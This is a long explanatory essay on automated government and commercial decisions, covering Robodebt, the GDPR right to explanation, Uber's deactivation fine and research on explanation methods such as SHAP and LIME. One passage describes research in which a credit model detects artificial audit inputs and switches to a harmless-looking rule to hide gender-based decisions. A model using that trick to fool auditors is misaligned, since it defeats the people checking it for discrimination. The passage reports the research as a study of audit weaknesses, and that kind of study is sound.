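Officials had doubts about the scheme's legality before it began. In November 2014 the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the Law Society Journal. The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme.

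By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting heavy public criticism. A government appeals tribunal rejected the use of averaging in numerous decisions, but it did not publish decisions at that level, so a ruling for one person did little to help others. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) reports that in September 2017 lawyers at the Department of Social Services asked for advice that would justify averaging, while people were questioning whether it was lawful.

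The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies, investigated Robodebt in 2017. The investigation could have stopped the scheme, but the acting Ombudsman left concerns about the scheme's legality out of the final report. The Royal Commission concluded that the report had given Robodebt "a veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

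Views of what officials had intended changed as more evidence came out. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that senior people had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. Two years later, in a preface that the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, Holmes wrote that there had been "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Holmes also described public servants going to great lengths to please ministers who wanted savings. This is evidence that some people meant to conceal the legal problem, which is different from wanting to take money from people who owed nothing. But anyone who knew of the problem and kept the scheme running could not plausibly blame the harm on ignorance.

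The victims' first settlement included A$112 million in compensation, as well as refunds and cancelled debts. Some victims then went back to court with evidence that the Royal Commission had uncovered, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

### How much of the harm opacity explains

In Arkansas, ignorance of the rule directly harmed people. The software gave them too few hours of care, and for most of 2016 nobody who could have corrected the error knew about it. Robodebt's operators, by contrast, understood the rule they were using. A clerk could have explained income averaging in a sentence, and anyone who had worked for only part of a year could have seen what was wrong with it.

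The debt notices did not explain the calculation clearly. If they had, Mia would at least have known what to dispute. A right to an explanation like the one in European law might have given her that information, but not the missing pay records. The case is also a rare chance to observe what happens after people learn of a harmful rule. Public knowledge of averaging did not stop the scheme. Critics were explaining its flaws by the end of 2016, but the government continued it for almost three more years.

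The 2014 legal advice was a more important secret. If the government had published it, ministers would have found it much harder to start the scheme. Disclosing either the advice or the calculation could have helped a debtor defeat the claim, but explaining the software would have revealed only the calculation.

Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that English law already requires officials who rely heavily on an AI system to inquire whether it is suitable and reliable. A duty like this would have been useful in Arkansas, where a few checks by hand could have exposed the errors. It would have been less useful in Australia, where officials asked whether averaging was lawful and went ahead even though lawyers had advised that it was not. The duty is also fairly weak, because English courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries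 sufficient.

South Africa has also tried to judge people's income from records collected for other purposes. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with no income and no other grant. Automated checks of bank accounts and government databases help decide who qualifies, according to allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026). A bank record can show that money arrived without showing whether it was a wage, a loan or a gift from a relative. Regulations introduced in April 2022 accepted only online applications and treated many automated decisions as final. Appeals were also online. The number of recipients fell from an initial 16 million to 5.6 million in 2022, but the regulations had also changed, so the fall does not measure how many refusals were mistaken. In January 2025 the High Court declared some of the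 regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal set a hearing for 25 August 2026.

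## A refused phone contract, deactivated Uber drivers and the right to an explanation

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that software makes about them. The EU's highest court defined that right in 2025, in a case that arose after a phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract and she tried to find out why. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software suspend drivers' accounts and for telling the drivers too little about it.

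Both cases fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. Three of its articles matter most here:

- **Article 13** applies when an organisation collects data from someone. If it will use the data for automated decisions, it must tell the person so and give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 14 imposes the same duty when the data come from somewhere else.
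- **Article 15(1)(h)** lets a person ask for this information later, for instance after a refusal.
- **Article 22** gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. An organisation relying on a contract or on consent must still let the person bring in a human, put their side and contest the decision.

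None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The phrase appears only in the regulation's preamble, which isn't binding by itself, and legal scholars argued for years about whether the right existed. Article 22 also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply when software recommends refusing a loan and a bank employee then makes up their own mind. It probably does apply if the employee clicks "confirm" on every recommendation, but the applicant can't see which happened.

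### When a score counts as the decision

Credit agencies had another way to avoid giving an explanation, because they only calculate scores and lenders decide whether to lend. After a lender turned down a person known as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in outline but kept the weights secret, arguing that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

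The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other firm "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to deal with someone. Otherwise the lender would have had to explain the score to the applicant without knowing how it worked, while the agency that did know would have had no duty to explain it. Arkansas had a similar problem because its health department made the decisions but outsiders understood the algorithm.

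### A €10 phone contract

The Austrian woman, whom the courts call CK, was turned down because of an automated credit assessment by a company that is now part of Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told her. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), she had received a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had been given "equal weighting".

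In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough. The company sent her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done its duty, so CK sued again.

To see why "equal weighting" explains so little, suppose a score is the average of three values and the phone company requires at least 50.

| Factor | Applicant's details | Value | Next value up |
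|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 38 | 60 | 75 from age 40 |
| Address | District A | 15 | 45 in District B |
| Time at address | 2 years | 60 | 66 from 5 years |

The applicant scores 45 and the company refuses her. All three factors have equal weight, but her address pulled her score down. In District B she would have scored 55. If she were 40, she would have scored exactly 50 and got the phone. Three more years at the same address would have raised her score only to 47. She could not work out any of this from the words "equal weighting".

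The court in Vienna asked a university professor what the company would have to disclose. As the CJEU summarises it, the professor's minimum list was:

1. the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
2. the mathematical formula that produced the score;
3. the value CK received for each factor;
4. the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

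With these four items, CK could have redone the calculation, as in the table, but could not have confirmed that the company had used it. To check that, the expert wanted a list of other people's scores, calculated by the same method in the six months before and after hers.

The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the Vienna court that referred the case to the CJEU, describes this check in more detail. The list would cover at least 100 scores, and the company would document how it had reached all of them, or at least 25 picked by the court. It would have to explain any score that the formula did not reproduce. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the company's computers. In the example, suppose another applicant had values of 60, 60 and 60 but the agency had reported a score of 38. The formula should give 60, so the agency either made a mistake or used a different rule.

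The court had a reason for wanting this much work done over a €10 contract. The company's information indicated that CK's credit standing was very good, although the phone company had refused her for poor credit. The Vienna court thought it highly likely that what the company had told the authority and the federal court was untrue. If so, explaining the same account more clearly would not have left CK better informed.

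### What the CJEU decided

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". An organisation must explain, concisely and clearly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to tell which of their data the system used, and the organisation cannot refuse to explain because the system is too complicated.

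The word "actually" matters for CK because the CJEU suggested that the company might have given her a different profile from the one it prepared for the phone company. If so, she was entitled to see the second profile. If the two results differed, the company also had to explain how it had reached the one that counted against her.

A company does not satisfy the duty to explain by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. Without this rule, a company could send a customer pages of algebra and say it had complied. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation). The applicant in the example might learn that she would have been accepted in District B.

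But someone can test a formula, which gives it one advantage over a plain explanation. The applicant cannot check the statement about District B unless somebody runs the system with a different address. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, and it did not say that CK could never obtain a formula. The explanation it described mainly helps a person argue against a decision. Checking whether the explanation is true remains largely a job for regulators and courts, which can demand information that the person never sees.

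The ruling on trade secrets makes that job easier. A company may have good reasons to keep part of its explanation secret, but it must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the comparison scores on the expert's list. Austrian law had generally denied access that would endanger a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a country cannot settle the question in advance.

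### The Austrian courts after the ruling

CK's case went back to Vienna, and apparently no outcome has been published yet. When the CJEU ruled, she had been waiting more than five years for the company to obey a final court order.

Other people benefited from the ruling sooner. In March 2025 the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, drew it to the attention of the trade body for credit agencies. That May the Federal Administrative Court applied it to a 2018 complaint against a credit agency, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. The agency had denied making automated decisions and said it had no specific scores for the complainant. The proceedings revealed that it had sent scores to other companies in 2016 and 2018, rating the person's credit as very good. The court rejected the agency's claim of trade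 secrecy because, despite repeated requests, the agency had not said which information was secret or handed it over for checking. The court gave the agency four weeks to explain itself.

This was probably the agency in CK's case, since the accounts of both cases date the agency's merger with another company to 29 September 2021. If so, its denial about scores is further evidence that courts should be slow to trust such a company's explanations.

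The authority went further in September 2025. After complaints initiated by the privacy group noyb, it prohibited the agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on scores about a complainant for use in automated decisions without their consent, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports. The prohibition applies only to that complainant and does not ban credit scoring in general.

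Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) then narrowed the right in two judgments on 11 June 2026. One concerned a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A lower court had ordered the agency to explain the score because firms that buy such scores generally rely on them. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned the order because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular decision about the man based on the score, and a mere possibility was not enough.

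This fits the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which refers to decisions covered by Article 22, but it can make an explanation hard to get. For example, an online shop might offer a customer only payment in advance, without saying why. To get an explanation from the credit agency, the customer may first have to show that the agency's score led to the shop's decision, which only the shop and the agency know.

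A German court, the LG Bayreuth, found a better answer in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). It presumed that a firm paying for an agency's scores relies on them heavily, but allowed the other side to prove otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the side that has the evidence. There would still have to be an actual decision, though, so someone whose score a shop looked up and ignored would have no claim.

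The second Austrian judgment was about the general statistics that an agency feeds into a score, which may be the same for many people. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, the court held that these are not personal data, so the general right to see one's own data does not cover them. In the earlier example, the applicant's address would be her personal data, but an average default rate for District A might not be. The court expressly left open whether an agency would have to disclose such figures when explaining a decision, though it would be hard to explain the applicant's refusal honestly without saying something about District A.

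Some companies now publish explanations without waiting for a complaint. In *Erklärung über die involvierte Logik in der Bonitätsprüfung* (2026), the Austrian phone company Magenta explains how it checks new customers' credit and accepts that the check is an automated decision under Article 22. A general statement like this gives customers some warning, but it can't tell a particular customer why the company turned them down, which is what CK wanted to know.

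### Uber's automated deactivations

Uber's drivers had a more urgent problem than CK did, because a deactivated driver cannot earn money through the app. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The complaint went to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), it had already contributed to fines of €10 million in 2023, for not informing drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024, for transferring data outside the EU.

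The 2026 fine concerns deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found that Uber's software had made three kinds of decision with no human involvement:

| What the software detected | Result for the driver |
|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Temporary deactivation |
| Low customer ratings | Temporary deactivation |
| Persistently low ratings | Permanent deactivation |

It concluded that these decisions broke the ban in Article 22, and that Uber had told drivers less about them than Article 13 requires. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which Europe's data protection authorities sit.

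Uber disputes much of this. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that, according to Uber, its policies include human reviews and give drivers a chance to object. Uber also says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. That may well be true, and it is compatible with the authority's findings on fraud, which cover only temporary deactivations. The two sides do conflict over low ratings, for which the authority found that software alone had sometimes deactivated drivers permanently. Uber says it never automated such decisions.

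Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, which works out to about €6.5 million per driver. But that count covers only one year of a period that ran from 2018 to 2022, and it leaves out everyone whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The total could be much larger, and Uber is in the best position to provide it. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, so the number of drivers was not the main input.

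Uber has appealed, and no court has yet made a final ruling. Rijo (2026) notes in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that three earlier Dutch fines against Uber are also unresolved. Such large fines are often reduced or overturned on appeal, so the findings are more informative than the amount. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action seeking compensation for drivers.

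Uber presumably knew its own rules, at least in outline, but drivers lacked this knowledge because of what Uber chose to tell them. Knowing the rules would have helped some drivers more than others. A driver who knew that a falling rating would soon get their account deactivated could try to raise the rating. But if a driver took a longer route to avoid roadworks, the software might flag the trip as an attempt to inflate the fare, and the driver could lose several days' income despite knowing the rule against detours. That driver would need to know which trip had caused the suspension, and would need someone at Uber with the time and authority to look at the evidence.

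### What counts as human review

Three years earlier, on 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had ruled on three cases that drivers brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps gig workers obtain their data, supported the drivers. Some of them had lost their Uber accounts after being accused of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed these cases, but the judges were not persuaded that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. They treated the deactivations as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them.

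The court also required the companies to explain some of their other automated systems, including those that allocated work and one that Ola used to score drivers for likely fraud. The companies argued that this would expose trade secrets and help dishonest drivers. The judges did not accept that this justified denying drivers a meaningful explanation, and the CJEU later took a similar position in CK's case.

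The ruling did not lead to an explanation straight away. That October, another Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not fully complied with it for two drivers, and ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties.

These rulings make it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by adding a reviewer at the end of an automated process. The reviewer must be able to change the result and, in practice, must also know why the software flagged the driver. The nurses in Arkansas could not change the result, so under the European approach the decision would probably still have counted as automated.

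### Newer rights in the EU and looser rules in Britain

Article 22 covers only decisions made without real human involvement, so much of the argument in these cases has been about whether it applies. Newer EU laws partly avoid this problem, while Britain has made it easier to use automated decision-making.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can get | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Significant decisions that software makes alone | The procedure and principles actually applied | May 2018 |
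| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit checks that involve automated processing | An explanation of the assessment, and a human review | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Originally 2 August 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive | Decisions about platform workers that software makes or supports | An explanation, with written reasons for a suspension | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
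| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, and a chance to contest it | February 2026 |

The new Consumer Credit Directive is broader than the GDPR in that a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the software's recommendation. A refused applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, and can ask the lender to reconsider. The directive would probably not have helped CK, because it excludes ongoing services that customers pay for in instalments as they receive them. An ordinary phone contract is such a service, although one that also financed a handset might count as credit.

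Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, also applies when a person makes the final decision with AI's help. The high-risk uses it covers include credit scoring and several kinds of decision about workers. But it covers only AI. A program that deactivates every driver whose average rating falls below a threshold set by a manager is unlikely to count as AI, because people wrote the whole rule. The GDPR covers such a program and would cover Australia's income averaging, which Article 86 would not. Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right.

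The starting date for Article 86 is not entirely clear. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring. The proposal would not postpone Article 86, but it would postpone the rules that define a high-risk system. Someone who invokes the article before those rules apply could therefore face the objection that no system is officially high-risk yet.

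For Uber drivers, the Platform Work Directive is the most useful of the new laws. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the company must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The driver who went round the roadworks could then respond to those reasons immediately. Drivers' protection will depend on how each country has written the directive into its own law, and the deadline for doing so has only just passed.

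Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent to let software make a significant decision alone, unless the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records. It must still tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British platform could therefore suspend a driver automatically and offer a review afterwards, and a driver who relies on each week's fares could lose income while waiting. The new EU rules require a person to make the decision before the driver is suspended.

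British law still lets people ask about the logic of automated decisions. British courts may consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings but need not follow them, because both came after Brexit. A refused applicant in Britain might therefore have to reopen the question of whether a credit score counts as a decision.

The EU may loosen its rules too. The Commission's proposals of November 2025 would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, expected negotiations over the changes to the GDPR to last at least two to three years (*DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25*, 2025).

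## Tests of the methods used to explain automated decisions

The CJEU suggested that a company might satisfy the duty to explain by telling people how much their result would have changed with different data. An analyst can produce such explanations without examining the model's internals, by running many cases through it and recording the outputs. Researchers have tested how accurate these explanations are and whether people can use them, and the results are fairly discouraging.

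A lender can truthfully tell an applicant that the algorithm's answer was "no". Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, call this a reason but not an explanation. On their account, a reason is an explanation only if it is relevant to what the person wants to know, lets them act in a more informed way, and is at least roughly true.

### One refusal explained in three ways

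Nora applies for a loan. The lender's model uses her monthly income in thousands of euros, the number of other loans she has and the number of payments she missed in the past year:

score = 40 + 10 × income − 10 × loans × missed payments

The lender accepts anyone who scores at least 50. Nora earns €3,000, has two loans and missed two payments. She scores 40 + 30 − 40 = 30, so the lender refuses her. The last term multiplies loans by missed payments, so each missed payment lowers the score by 10 points for someone with one loan and by 20 for someone with two. This makes it hard to say how much of Nora's low score is due to her loans and how much to her missed payments.

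**SHAP** divides the score among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, using a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members. The analyst first picks a baseline, such as a typical customer who earns €4,000, has one loan and has missed no payments. This customer scores 80. The analyst then replaces the customer's details with Nora's in every possible combination:

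| Details taken from Nora | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Income | 70 |
| Loans | 80 |
| Missed payments | 60 |
| Income and loans | 70 |
| Income and missed payments | 50 |
| Loans and missed payments | 40 |
| All three | 30 |

The Shapley value of input *j* is:

φⱼ = Σ [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S* is a set of inputs that already have Nora's values, |*S*| is the number of inputs in that set, and *v* is the resulting score. The sum covers every set that leaves out *j*. In effect, the analyst changes the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference that changing *j* makes to the score.

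With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 when *S* is empty or contains two inputs, and 1/6 when it contains one. Changing the number of loans makes no difference unless the missed payments have already changed, and then it costs 20 points:

loans = (1/3 × 0) + (1/6 × 0) + (1/6 × −20) + (1/3 × −20) = −10

Changing the missed payments costs 20 points if the number of loans has not yet changed and 40 if it has:

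missed payments = (1/3 × −20) + (1/6 × −20) + (1/6 × −40) + (1/3 × −40) = −30

Income always costs 10 points. The three values add up to −50, the difference between Nora's score and the typical customer's.

But the analyst could also have compared Nora with someone the lender only just accepts, such as a person who earns €2,000, has one loan and missed one payment. That person scores exactly 50, and the same calculation gives different values:

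| Input | Compared with the typical customer | Compared with the borderline applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | +10 |
| Loans | −10 | −15 |
| Missed payments | −30 | −15 |
| Total | −50 | −20 |

Nora's income counts against her in one comparison and in her favour in the other, and both columns are correct. The second is probably more useful to her because it accounts for the 20 points she was short, but a lender could publish whichever made its refusal look more respectable. In practice, analysts usually average over a sample of customers, and their choice of sample affects the result in the same way. When a model has many inputs, they also have to estimate the values, since even 20 inputs produce more than a million combinations.

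**LIME**, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), replaces a complicated model with a simple one that is roughly right for people like Nora. The analyst invents applicants similar to her, runs them through the lender's model and fits a straight-line formula to the scores, giving more weight to the closest applicants. If the invented applicants have one to three loans and one to three missed payments, spread evenly, with incomes spread evenly around hers, the result is:

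approximate score = 80 + 10 × income − 20 × loans − 20 × missed payments

This approximation gives Nora the correct score of 30, but it can be badly wrong for people unlike her. Someone with the same income and five loans, all paid on time, would score 70 under the real model and 10 under the approximation. The formula also depends on how widely the analyst samples. If the analyst invented applicants with zero to eight loans and weighted them all equally, the estimated deduction for a missed payment would double to 40 points.

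A **counterfactual explanation** gives a change that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made the idea popular in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). To find one for Nora's income, the analyst keeps her other details the same and solves:

40 + 10 × income − 40 ≥ 50

The applicant would have reached 50 with an income of €5,000 a month, €2,000 more than she earns, or with one fewer loan or one fewer missed payment. A lender that mentions only income tells her the truth but leaves out the easiest remedy, which may be to pay off a small loan.

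### How the methods fail

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and sometimes about whether an input had raised or lowered the model's output. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had run into such disagreements in their own work. They had no principled way to resolve them and relied on rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

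Some disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. In Nora's case, SHAP with the typical customer as its baseline explains why she scored below that customer, and it makes missed payments three times as important as loans. LIME estimates what a small change would do to her score, and it rates one more loan and one more missed payment as equally bad. An applicant who receives only one of these results would have trouble telling what it measures.

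*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) argues, from many worked examples and supporting theory, that the Shapley values SHAP estimates can mislead people about which inputs matter, even when calculated exactly. Switching to another method does not reliably solve the problem. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) reports a benchmark in which no method was best across all the conditions tested, and warns that people who choose a method by its reputation may get explanations that sound plausible but are inaccurate.

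A dishonest operator can exploit these methods. SHAP and LIME both test a model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real applicant. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that detected these cases. One model, built with data on German loan applicants, decided real applications by gender but switched to a harmless-looking rule, based on the size of the loan payments relative to income, when it detected an artificial case. LIME usually identified the harmless-looking rule as the basis for the model's decisions, while SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. Nora's lender could do the same by refusing every woman who applied and using the published formula only on artificial applicants.

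This experiment shows what an operator determined to cheat could do, but it does not measure how often operators cheat. It also assumes that the operator knows roughly how an investigator will generate the test cases. Comparing how many real men and women the lender accepted would expose the trick, but Nora cannot make that comparison from her own explanation.

Honest explanations can also cause problems. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw how it calculated them. The model used either two inputs or eight.

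Participants who could see how the two-input model worked were better at predicting its output, but no better at deciding when to follow its advice. The model priced the unusual apartments far too high, including one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the calculation were worse at correcting these errors than those who could not. The researchers' best guess was that the extra figures distracted people from how unusual the apartments were.

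The participants were ordinary people doing an unfamiliar online task, so a trained loan officer might do better. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that staff who can read a model will catch its mistakes. Knight's employees could have read their code, and anyone at the Australian benefits agency could have understood income averaging.

### Whether explanations help people overturn decisions

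An applicant can use an explanation to change their circumstances, which researchers call *recourse*, or to challenge the decision, which they call *contestability*. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. Advice to earn €2,000 more assumes that the refusal was right, so if Nora thinks it was wrong, she needs evidence of an error instead.

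Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out what would count as an error by the lender's own standards. The lender wants to accept Nora if:

*p*(*x*) > τ

Here *x* is her true data, *p*(*x*) is the real probability that someone with those data will repay, and τ is the lowest probability the lender will accept. But the lender doesn't know *p* and may have the wrong *x*, so the test it actually applies is:

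*p̂*(*x̃*) > τ

where *p̂* is its model's estimate and *x̃* is the data on file. The refusal is mistaken if the two tests give different answers. Even when they agree, Nora might have been someone who would have repaid, because people with the same data do not all behave alike.

The researchers then proved that three common methods, used with ordinary intuitions about fairness, cannot establish that Nora's refusal was mistaken. For example, Nora may learn from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan if she had one loan fewer. She may object that she and an applicant with one loan fewer are so similar that they should get the same answer. If she is right, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but perhaps it should have refused the other applicant as well.

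LIME has a similar weakness. If it shows that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chances, most people would suspect a fault. Even if they are right, the proof guarantees only that the model's estimate is wrong for some similar applicant, and the error may be too small to change any decision. A third method, Anchors, finds conditions that almost always produce the same result, such as "at least two loans and two missed payments leads to refusal". An applicant may know a good reason why those conditions should not be decisive, but this too can show only that the model gets a similar case wrong. Since nearly every model makes some errors, the lender could accept the point and keep its decision.

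The proofs do not cover SHAP. Freiesleben and colleagues expect even less from a version of it that uses counterfactuals, because it relies heavily on predictions for people quite unlike the applicant. They also assume that the applicant's intuitions are correct, but they may not be. For example, a lender may be right to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

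They propose three other kinds of evidence:

- **Wrong data.** Suppose one of Nora's missed payments belongs to another person with the same name. With one missed payment she would have scored 50. The lender cannot easily dispute this without admitting that it distrusts its own model.
- **Missing data.** The model may not know that Nora has signed a contract for a better-paid job. The researchers prove that an ideal model would make no more mistakes, on average, if it took additional evidence into account.
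- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts from. Other choices could have produced a model that performed just as well overall but accepted Nora.

The argument from disagreement comes with a formula. If the lender trained ten such models and four accepted Nora while six refused her, at least four of them must be wrong about her, whichever answer is correct. The chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her is therefore at least:

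min(share that accept, share that refuse) = 0.4

The 6–4 split between the models seems a weaker ground for reversing the decision than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest. If the lender should refuse Nora, the four models that accepted her were wrong and the model the lender used was right. Still, the split is a good reason for a person to look at her application again, and the lender could measure it before sending a refusal.

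Wrong data is the most practical of the three, because Nora can check for it herself. She needs to see the values the lender used and find out what the model would have done with the correct ones. The researchers would let applicants run a limited number of such tests, although they accept that this could reveal trade secrets and that extra evidence could be expensive to handle. Such a test would have helped CK in Austria, whose refusal did not fit the company's account of her credit standing.

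But the approach depends on the lender wanting to make correct decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that many disputes are adversarial and leave open who would supply the evidence and settle the argument in those cases.

*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compared methods for explaining AI decisions with the requirements of several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. It found that each area required different things from an explanation and that existing methods did not fully provide them, mainly because they fell short on correctness and on estimating how far the result should be trusted. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a later systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that research meant to connect the law with these methods mostly fails to do so.

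Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that technical explanations of credit scores often create a "regulatory fiction", in which a lender formally complies with the law but the customer learns nothing useful. Developers mostly designed the methods to find bugs and improve models. In studies Górski cites, even lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output, which highlighted passages of text instead of giving the facts and arguments they expected. Figures for a whole model can also mislead a particular customer. For example, income might have half the weight across all applications, while one person is refused because of their credit history.

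Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions as well as explain them. A judge who follows an expert's opinion still has to give reasons, and cannot just say that the expert decided. Similarly, a bank would set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument connecting them to the refusal. Nora's bank might say that it does not lend to people struggling with several debts, and that it relied on two missed payments in March and May. She could then answer that the missed payment in May was not hers.

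Górski argues for giving customers justifications, which are closer to what Müller thinks people want when they ask "why?" than a cause alone. But a bank could write a persuasive justification that has little to do with how its model reached the result. European law requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", so a justification can add to a truthful explanation but cannot replace it. Górski's argument is also a legal one and includes no experiment showing that customers who receive justifications overturn more mistakes.

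Explaining an automated decision can discourage people from objecting to it. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes research in which explaining how the AI worked increased people's trust in court rulings made with its help and made them less inclined to appeal against an unfavourable one. This saves time if the ruling is right, but makes a mistake less likely to be corrected if it is wrong. A fall in complaints is therefore poor evidence that an operator's explanations are working.

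### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use models that people can read instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because if it matched the model in every case, the organisation could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and it isn't easy to tell which cases those are.

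The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate. Rudin replies that this is often untrue for data that fit in a table with meaningful columns, such as income or number of loans. Many different models usually predict such data about equally well, and when there are many, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Her best-known example is a rule for predicting whether a defendant in Florida will be arrested again within two years:

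1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. If the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. If the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from one Florida county, a short rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use and whose formula is secret. Anyone can see that the short rule penalises young men and can argue about whether it should, though the comparison does not show that either is a good basis for sentencing.

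Similar evidence comes from lending. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build a black-box model of loan repayment and explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead and found that it was about as accurate as the black boxes.

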